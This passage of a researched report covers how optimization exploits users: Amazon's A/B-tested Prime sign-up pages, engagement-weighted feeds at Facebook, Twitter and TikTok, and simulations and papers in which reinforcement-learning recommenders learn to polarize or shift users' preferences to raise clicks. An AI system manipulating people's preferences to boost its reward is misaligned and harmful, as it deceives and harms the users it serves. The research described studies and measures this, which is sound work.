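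European rules are more specific. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a customer can reclaim an extra payment that a seller obtained through a pre-ticked box, and EU law does not accept such a box as consent to cookies. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, intentionally or not, but this ban does not apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data-protection law. Since 19 June 2026, businesses that sell to consumers online must also provide a clear function for withdrawing from a contract during the cooling-off period, which is usually 14 days, so the function doesn't help someone who discovers an unwanted subscription a year later.

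Whether a page breaks these rules depends mostly on how it affects customers. In the Amazon case, the court asked what a reasonable consumer would notice and understand. A company therefore could not defend an unclear page by showing that it had chosen the page through an A/B test and that nobody had meant to mislead.

### Finding a trick and keeping it

Testing can help a company discover a trick, or it can make a known trick expensive to give up. In both main cases, the evidence that testing discovered the trick is weak. The campaigns used a device that marketers already knew. Amazon allegedly tested its sign-up pages constantly, but the public documents don't establish whether the confusing button came from a test or from a designer who expected it to work.

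The evidence that tests help to keep a trick in place is much stronger, although it rests largely on the FTC's account. An internal Amazon memo from 2020, quoted by the FTC, called the company's approach short-sighted because experiments focused on sign-ups and paid members, with the existing pages as the baseline. Almost any correction would look like a loss by those measures. Another memo called clearer pages a "bad guy" for total membership and said that projects to make pages clearer therefore kept ending up too low on the priority list.

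Amazon could have learned the loss from clearer pages from its accounts, without an experiment, but a randomized test links the loss to a particular button or line of text before the company makes the change everywhere. That makes it easy for a manager with a subscriber target to reject the change. The manager is still responsible, since executives could have accepted the loss and briefly did in September 2020.

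Amazon's own researchers understood why the Prime sign-up design worked and had explained why customers pressed the wrong button. The company allegedly kept the button anyway because the explanation did not change the sign-up count. Counting only members who used Prime would have been a better measure, but the FTC alleges that Amazon encouraged people who had joined unknowingly to start using the benefits, which would have raised that count too.

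## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media platform chooses from millions of posts for each user, and it chooses again each time the user opens the app. On Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, users write around 400 million posts a day and each reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform removes clearly illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user and ranks them mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means measured activity such as clicks, comments, viewing time or return visits.

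### How a post gets its score

Models trained on records of past behaviour estimate how likely a particular user is to like a post, comment on it or share it, and how long they will watch if it is a video. The platform multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Gizmodo reprinted a simplified version of TikTok's formula, from an internal document that an employee had given to *The New York Times*:

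score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Each P is the predicted probability of a response, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value the company puts on that response. TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, the company's primary goal was to add daily active users, and it treated likes, comments and viewing time as things that bring users back.

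In an invented example, a platform has three posts to show one user. A like is worth 1 point and a share is worth 5, and the engineers are deciding whether a comment should be worth 1 point or 15.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score if a comment is worth 1 | Score if a comment is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.60 |
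| Gardening video | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Political insult | 5% | 6% | 2% | 0.21 | 1.05 |

When a comment is worth 1 point, the photo ranks first and the insult last. Raising the value to 15 points puts the insult first by a wide margin, although the posts and predictions are the same. The insult ranks first whenever a comment is worth more than 3.75 likes. The formula has no term for what a comment says, so an outraged reply adds as many points as a friendly one.

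Platforms also run A/B tests on the ranking itself and keep the versions that bring people back, so they search over the ranking's weights as well as over posts.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Towards the end of 2017, activity on Facebook was falling, with fewer comments, likes and reshares. Metz reports for CNN Business that the company quickly planned a new score for its News Feed, called "meaningful social interactions", and launched it in early 2018. The score gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and also depended on how the people involved were connected. Facebook said it was meant to encourage exchanges between friends and family. Much of the public evidence about the score comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied and disclosed in 2021.

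As of January 2018, Facebook's ranking gave a like 1 point, a reshare 5 and a written comment 15 to 30, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reported that emoji reactions such as "love", "sad" and "angry" had counted five times as much as a like since 2017. The company based the emoji weight on a guess about psychology, that a post which drew a reaction "had made a greater emotional impression than a like" (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2021).

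Some Facebook researchers soon saw a problem with that reasoning. One warned that the feed could contain more controversial content than agreeable content, and that the weights might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

Publishers noticed the effects. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that the post received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. At the minimum of 15 points each, the comments would have been worth 240,000 points, while the shares would have been worth 65,000. BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal posts had trouble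 finding an audience. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to make bad content.

Political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India similarly told Facebook's researchers that the change had forced them to "skew negative" in their posts, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, which summarizes the *Journal*'s reporting. These accounts are suggestive, but BuzzFeed had reason to criticize the change because it had lost traffic it depended on, and a party that attacks its opponents has reason to blame an algorithm.

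Facebook's later changes to the weights are better evidence. In spring 2020 the company reduced the role of some of these signals for posts on health and civic subjects. By September 2020 it had cut the value of reactions to between 0 and 2 points, with the angry emoji at 0. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall. If that is right, the extra weight on anger had been making the feed worse for nearly three years without producing the engagement meant to justify it.

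Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had resisted some other fixes because he worried that they would reduce engagement. Facebook argued that political division long predated its ranking change. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told The Wall Street Journal that people will exploit any optimization in some ways, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

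The Facebook documents don't show whether people wanted the angrier posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users that question. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers separately retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed together in random order. They rated the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing the two sets separates the effect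 of the ranking from the effect of choosing whom to follow, at least in the short run, since over longer periods the ranking also influences whom people follow.

Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings. If they followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the most recent tweets.) The algorithm's tweets also expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, and they made readers feel worse about the opposing side. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading them, but also slightly happier. The ranking therefore amplified emotion in general, and anger most of all.

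Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. That extra time was therefore weak evidence that people liked the political tweets the algorithm chose.

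Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the same tweets, ranked by what each person said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan. However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People who are asked what they want may choose a more comfortable feed rather than a fairer one. The study reranked only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better.

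A later study of X suggests how a feed could end up with so much that its users dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the algorithm amplified. Users' likes and reposts agreed with their values, but their replies agreed much less, and Democrats' replies slightly conflicted with their values.

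Code that Twitter published in 2023 weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A user who replies to object to a post may therefore receive more posts like it, object to those too, and receive still more. Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. Their data on behavior after the feeds were collected cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

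### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Guess and colleagues (2023) tested whether ranking by engagement makes people more hostile by giving a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election campaign. These users' affective polarization, meaning hostility towards the opposing party, did not change significantly. They spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

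This result counts against the simple claim that ranked feeds make Americans dislike each other. The study doesn't test every effect ranking might have, since nearly everyone else kept the ranked feed. As Milli and colleagues point out, publishers and politicians still had the same reasons to write posts that would score well, and those posts also appear in a chronological feed.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied how much hostile or antidemocratic political content people saw and left the rest of the ranking alone. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and used a browser extension to rearrange their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After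 three days with an unmodified feed, some participants spent a week with flagged posts pushed far down, and others spent it with extra flagged posts added. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each shift equals about three years of change in American attitudes. In surveys placed inside the feed, anger also differed by about 5 points out of 100, though the emotional effects had faded by the end of the study. Most participants noticed no change in how X worked.

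Neither change had a significant effect on likes, shares or time spent. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranker may therefore show people a lot of hostility just because it shows them a lot of politics. This seems at odds with the audit of Twitter, in which the political tweets chosen by the algorithm were much angrier than the most recent ones. But the findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the audit measured anger while Piccardi and colleagues measured a list of antidemocratic attitudes, and the owner's priorities and parts of the platform's code changed between the two studies.

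A platform could apparently remove much of this hostility while losing little engagement, so hostile posts are a weaker example of an exploit than they seem from the Facebook story. The evidence for a lasting effect on people's attitudes is weaker still, because the experiment that found an effect ran for a week and the one that ran for three months found none.

### TikTok's 260 videos

Anger is only one cause of engagement. TikTok's feed plays short videos one after another, and its critics worry more that people can't stop watching. In October 2024, 14 attorneys general sued the company over its effects on young people. They blacked out quotations from internal documents they had obtained on condition of confidentiality, but in Kentucky's complaint the black boxes hid the text without deleting it. Sylvia Goodman, a public-radio reporter, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that she had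 copied the text into a new document and could read all of it. A judge then sealed the complaint.

AP's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that TikTok used the term "habit moment" for the point at which a new user has watched at least 260 videos in their first week. The number appeared in presentations about keeping more users. Kentucky's lawyers argued that, because videos can be as short as 8 seconds, an average user is "likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes.

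The arithmetic works only if every video has the minimum length. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos take over two hours, which is not much for a week. The lawyers also made the step from habit to addiction themselves. The press accounts don't explain how TikTok got its number, but a company can find such a threshold without a theory of habit, by checking how many videos new users watched and which of them were still using the app later. This wouldn't show that the 260th video has any effect on users, because people who enjoy the app will watch more from the start.

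*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that TikTok tested a prompt reminding teenagers of a 60-minute daily limit. Average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The company measured the tool's success partly by whether press coverage improved public trust, and a project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent". According to the complaint, TikTok planned to reconsider the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. The FTC similarly alleged that Amazon rejected clearer sign-up pages because it judged them by the number of sign-ups.

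TikTok employees also experimented with test accounts. One employee followed several accounts that posted sad material and wrote that it took 20 minutes to end up in a "negative" bubble, and that watching the videos had lowered their mood.

The documents contain one clear case of a ranker promoting something its owner did not want. After press reports about minors on TikTok's live-streaming service, the company investigated and found that viewers were sending virtual gifts in return for sexual performances, some by children. An internal document quoted in the State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) says that such streams did well on most of the business's measures, and that the service promoted them "because Algo prioritizes engagement". Nobody needs to have designed that result, because the streams collected gifts and attention, which the algorithm counted in their favour.

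TikTok replied that the Kentucky complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. It pointed to safeguards such as default time limits and the removal of suspected underage users. Because the complaint is sealed, outsiders can't easily check the quotations against the full documents.

### Courts and regulators in 2026

Thousands of lawsuits in the US accuse social media companies of designing their platforms to be addictive. On 25 March 2026, in the first to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta had appealed by 10 July, according to AP (2026).

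Most of the later cases have ended in settlements. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) later put the total at up to $18 billion, covering nearly every state and territory. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two teenagers, began on 28 October, but the defendants all settled before the jury reached a verdict. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both teenagers, Meta settled with the second teenager on 30 October, and Snapchat's owner Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

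These cases are weaker evidence about ranking than the headlines imply, because the two teenagers blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which people designed and which work the same way for every user. To find a company negligent for adding these features, a jury doesn't need to consider what the company's algorithm learned from clicks.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalized recommendations. It issued a second finding, on the protection of minors, in July. On 6 November it issued a third, that TikTok had failed to assess or limit the "rabbit holes" its feed creates by recommending ever more of what a user has watched,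 including videos about sadness, isolation and body image. Officials called the third finding their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to what users say they prefer, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). TikTok already had a "not interested" button, which the Commission considers ineffective. The company called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". It can respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

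The Commission opened an investigation into Facebook and Instagram in May 2024, partly over the same concerns about addictive design and rabbit holes. Officials described the November finding against TikTok as the first of its kind, so the Commission had evidently made no such finding about Meta's ranking by then.

### Who knew about anger and habit

An engagement ranker predicts how a particular person will respond to a particular post, so it contains an implicit human model, unlike a headline test, which is a blind search. The model can be very narrow. To rank the political insult first, the ranker needs only an estimate that the user has a 6% chance of commenting, and nothing in the formula represents anger or regret. Predicting the next response is also a more limited task than planning to change what someone will respond to months later.

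The ranking algorithm learns from a great many responses. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues viewed an average of 158 posts a day. At that rate, one person gives the platform over a thousand observations a week, counting the posts they scroll past. That is nearly a third as many as an average Upworthy headline collected from all its visitors.

The companies' staff did some psychology themselves. Facebook's staff reasoned about what an emoji reveals, and TikTok's staff studied compulsive use. But Facebook's ranking went wrong where the theory was least developed. The engineers were probably right that a reaction shows stronger feeling than a like, but they gave angry and loving reactions the same weight, so the ranking favoured posts that produced either.

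Whether the result is manipulation depends on what users would say about it. Few people would object to seeing more of a friend's photos because they often comment on them. Someone who argues with a stranger and then gets more posts from similar strangers has more reason to object, and in the Twitter audit, people rated the algorithm's political tweets lower on average. The difference was modest, though, and some of those users may have wanted the argument.

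Much of the searching also took place outside the software, as publishers and political parties tried different posts, watched the engagement counts and wrote more of whatever had spread. Peretti's staff could learn from 16,000 comments what kind of post to write next without knowing Facebook's formula.

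## Recommenders that can gain by changing their users

The engagement rankers behind most feeds predict a user's response to the next post. Engineers have also built recommenders scored on everything a user does over a session or several days. Such a recommender can raise its score by showing people what they already like, or by making them easier to please.

### Myopic and long-horizon objectives

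Engineers describe the problem as a loop. At step t the user is in a state s, which covers their interests, beliefs and mood. The recommender picks an item, and the user's response earns a reward r, such as 1 for a click. The user then moves to a new state, which may depend on the item. A myopic objective counts only the reward for the current item. A long-horizon objective adds up the later ones too:

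r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. Setting it to 0 gives the myopic objective.

The recommender can't observe a user's state directly and has only a record of their behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An item can also change a user's interests, which changes their later clicks and so the total reward, even if the software doesn't represent interests at all.

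In an invented example, a recommender makes ten recommendations to one user. A balanced item gets 0.5 clicks on average and leaves the user unchanged. The first provocative item gets 0.3, but it changes the user so that every later provocative item gets 0.9. Ten provocative items therefore get 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4 clicks on average, compared with 5.0 for ten balanced ones.

The best choice for a user who has not yet shifted depends on how many recommendations are left:

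| Recommendations left | Total if the next item is balanced | Total if the next item is provocative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8.4 |

Each total assumes the best possible choices afterwards. A myopic recommender always compares 0.5 with 0.3, as in the first row, and picks the balanced item. A recommender scored on all ten steps picks the provocative item immediately. The shift would still be worthwhile if it took six provocative items at 0.3 each, because the total would be 5.4.

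Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, can find this out from the scores alone. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from showing item a in state s. After each response, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest Q in the next state)

and it sometimes tries an item at random. At first the provocative item looks like a loss. But after enough trials the method has a high estimate for the state that follows a provocative item, and the update passes that value back to the item that led there. The calculation contains no information about what makes an item provocative or why it changes anyone.

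The myopic recommender isn't entirely safe either. If a random trial shifts the user, provocative items will then earn 0.9, and the recommender will show only those.

### An incentive that training can expose

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that removing the long horizon, by setting the discount factor γ to 0, can fail to stop a recommender from changing its users because of how engineers train it. An incentive is hidden, in the paper's terms, when a behaviour would improve the score but the learner acts as if it would not.

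One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A myopic learner should therefore never cooperate, and the learners almost never did with ordinary training.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it ranks them by their latest reward, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had γ = 0 and the same rewards, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Learners that had happened to cooperate earlier had higher rewards when ranked, so the procedure copied them.

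This happened even when the ranking came after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner cooperating now probably also cooperated just before, so cooperation correlates with high rewards. Q-learning with γ = 0 and no population can be misled by the same correlation, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

By the same logic, a company could expose the incentive without using a long-horizon algorithm. It could A/B test several click predictors and keep the one that brings the most people back over a month, which would serve the same function as the outer ranking. Krueger and colleagues didn't test that case, but they simulated a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. In the simulation, showing an article always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The researchers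 ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without.

With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, so weaker ones apparently could not exploit it. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the result concerns how much the training procedure adds to it.

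They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political feed that recommends 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They used five types of user. The "strong left" type, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing a post from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

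A Q-learning system received only six numbers about each user: how many posts it had shown from each source, and how many of those the user had clicked. With left-wing users, it learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then showed them left-wing posts, which they had become keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists centrist posts, since nothing it showed them would change their clicks. The system also used the strategy on types of user that were not in the training data.

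The researchers supplied the psychology by writing the rule that opposing posts polarize people, but they did not write the strategy. The six counters contain very little that could be called a model of a mind.

The strategy didn't gain much. Showing a strong left user only left-wing posts would get about 12 clicks, and the three stages could get at most about 15. A crude alternative did about as well as the learned strategy by recommending ten posts at random and then staying with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the system settled on polarizing people every time they retrained it, even though other strategies were available. However, the crude alternative would also have shown partisans about three opposing posts in its random stage, so some of its clicks may have come from polarization too.

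They also propose a test for whether a recommender exploits its influence. It does if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on what people want. Researchers can run this comparison in a simulation but not with real people, because they can't switch off a feed's influence and retrain the system.

### Measuring the shift and penalizing it

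*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating how a recommender will change people before a company releases it. In the paper's simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle, and users engage more with an item the closer it lies to that direction. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences lie at either of two places on the circle also choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

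The researchers scored each recommender in three ways. The first score is ordinary engagement. The second measures how well the items users chose would have suited their original preferences, and the third measures how well those items would have suited the preferences users develop when a recommender picks items at random.

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with original preferences | Fit with preferences under random items |
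|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by gathering users in one part of the circle, where they chose items they would not have wanted before. The myopic one pushed users the same way, but less strongly. Training on all three scores largely prevented the shift. It also reduced engagement by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that few companies would accept voluntarily.

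Because nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The network overestimated the combined score of the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalized one. The safeguard therefore depends on a fairly detailed human model, since the model has to predict how people's preferences will change.

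Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to change users. All three simulations show that trial and error can find a way to gain from changing users if one exists and the system gets enough practice. They can't show how often this is possible in real feeds.

### Long horizons at YouTube and elsewhere

YouTube has used reinforcement learning for years. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a recommender trained with REINFORCE. The system learns from records of what an earlier recommender showed, which overrepresent the items that recommender favored. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of this problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old recommender had mostly shown the worst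 ones. A learner that used the records without correction settled on the middling items. The correction weights each record by the new system's probability of showing the item divided by the old system's. With those weights, the learner found the best item.

Learning from records makes elaborate manipulation harder to discover. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that learns only from past sessions and multiplies off-policy correction weights together over several steps. If the old system never showed seven right-wing posts in a row to a left-wing user, the records contain no evidence of what would follow.

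*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a live test on YouTube that comes close to a direct comparison of long and short horizons. For three weeks, a small share of users got recommendations chosen to maximize predicted engagement over several days, while a control group kept a system that maximized immediate engagement. Both systems used the same network design and the same information about users. The long-horizon group consistently spent more time per session, and the difference was statistically significant.

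Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a later system that YouTube launched on its watch page and then on its home page and Shorts. It ranks each video by

(chance of a click) ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × lift

where lift is how much more future reward YouTube can expect if the user clicks on the video than if they leave the page. Any lasting effect of a video counts towards its lift, whether it taught the user to cook or made them angrier. The first version improved YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and adding the chance of leaving improved it by a further 0.66%. The system has only about 10,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), though it also draws on predictions from larger models. It trains on the past few days of behaviour, so it can hardly learn to make a change in someone that takes months to pay off.

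This system's reward includes people's satisfaction with what they watch, as well as clicks and minutes. Xu, Badam and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* that surveys asking people to rate what they watched add information that engagement data lack. Crude clickbait should therefore earn less reward, but the incentive to change people remains, because someone whose tastes have shifted may still be satisfied.

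Other companies have followed. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video platform that rewards its recommender for a weighted combination of viewing time, likes, shares and comments. The engineers chose the weights by studying how each response relates to the time people later spend in the app. Spotify optimizes podcast recommendations for long-term listening, on the hypothesis that good recommendations help people form habits around particular shows. Here the designers themselves set out to change behaviour. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), which describes Spotify's system, also says that companies "almost invariably" train recommenders on short-term measures.

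A longer horizon can also protect users. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) models manipulative or provocative content that wins attention now but makes people use the service less later. Suppose a provocative item in the invented example earned 0.9 once but left the user so distrustful that every later step earned 0.2. The total over ten steps would be 2.7 instead of 5.0. The myopic recommender would still show the item, while the long-horizon one would avoid it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues report in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They also prove, for a simple class of cases with a one-way shift, that a long enough horizon always makes the shift worthwhile if the shifted user yields a higher average reward in the long run.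 Lengthening the horizon therefore removes the incentive for tricks that eventually drive people away, but adds one for changes that keep them engaged.

### The thin evidence from real users

The live tests measured engagement, satisfaction or retention, not whether people's preferences had changed. *SWIM* (2026) reports a typical result from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app whose more than 400 million daily users average over two hours a day on it. In a seven-day test on 5% of the traffic, a new system for choosing between lists of videos raised time in the app by 0.351%, or about 25 seconds per person per day. The extra time could come from better videos, stronger habits or changed tastes.

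Carroll and colleagues (2022) wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have clarified why this is hard to measure, but they have not measured it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign promoted one category of content, and people's feeds still contained more of it after the campaign ended. The study attributes this to the recommender rather than to a lasting change in taste, because the recommender had rarely shown these users the category before and so had never learned that they liked it. Click records can look much the same whether a recommender creates an interest or discovers an existing one.

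*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a further weakness of ordinary A/B tests. Only a small group gets the new recommender, while the old one still shapes what is popular, what creators make and the data used to train future versions. The test results can therefore differ from what would happen if everyone had the new system.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment that randomly varied which kinds of titles Netflix promoted to eight groups of about a million users each. A similar experiment could give one group a myopic recommender and another a long-horizon one for several months, then switch both to the same feed and compare what they choose. A lasting difference would be good evidence that the recommender's horizon had changed people's preferences.

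Where companies can't or won't run live experiments, researchers mostly simulate the loop between recommender and user. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses language models with invented personalities and memories as the users. These simulated users are more detailed than models that represent a user's tastes as a direction on a circle, but their tastes change however the language model makes them change. Real users may also resist being influenced. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their preferences, and finds conditions under which the recommendations eventually stop affecting their opinions directly.

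### Deciding which changes are illegitimate

The researchers who raise these worries accept that every recommender changes preferences, as do librarians, teachers and friends. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people from one with an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer the first, because people should be able to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

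The objection must therefore be to particular changes, but the mathematics doesn't distinguish them from other changes. In the invented example, the provocative items could be jazz records and the balanced ones pop songs. The listener enjoys the first jazz record less than a pop song, but comes to like jazz more than they ever liked pop. The scores would still be 0.3 and then 0.9, but few listeners would complain.

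Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the example of Bob, a user whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories before he is converted, but always wants to afterwards. The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count and finds a fault in each. Using Bob's original preferences can lock people into views they would have outgrown, while using his final preferences allows the system to convert him. The most cautious rule allows an action only if every possible version of Bob would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, and no other action passes that test in his case.

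*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone. The limit needs a baseline for how the person would have developed under some other system, and according to the paper, the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life. Random recommendations are a convenient baseline, but they aren't neutral. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues (2022), users who got random items drifted in the opposite direction from users of the trained recommenders.

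The working definition of manipulation has the same problem because it depends on what the person would object to. Someone who would have objected to the feed before seeing the first provocative item may defend it after the tenth, so the answer could depend on when the person is asked.

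## Slot machines and mobile games tuned on player data

Gambling machines and mobile games also earn more when people keep coming back, and their makers, unlike the makers of feeds, control whether the player wins.

On an old mechanical slot machine, players could roughly estimate the odds by watching the reels. Three reels with 22 positions each have 10,648 combinations, so the rarest possible jackpot came up about once in 10,648 spins. Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, explains how a 1984 patent by Inge Telnaes removed that limit. A computer picks a random stop on a longer "virtual reel", and the physical reel only displays the result. In one game, a high-paying symbol filled 2 of the 22 positions on the physical reel, but only 2 of the 64 virtual stops led to it. If all three reels worked this way, three of these symbols would come up once in 32,768 spins, rather than the once in 1,331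 that the visible reels suggest. Telnaes wrote that designers could use the method to make a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

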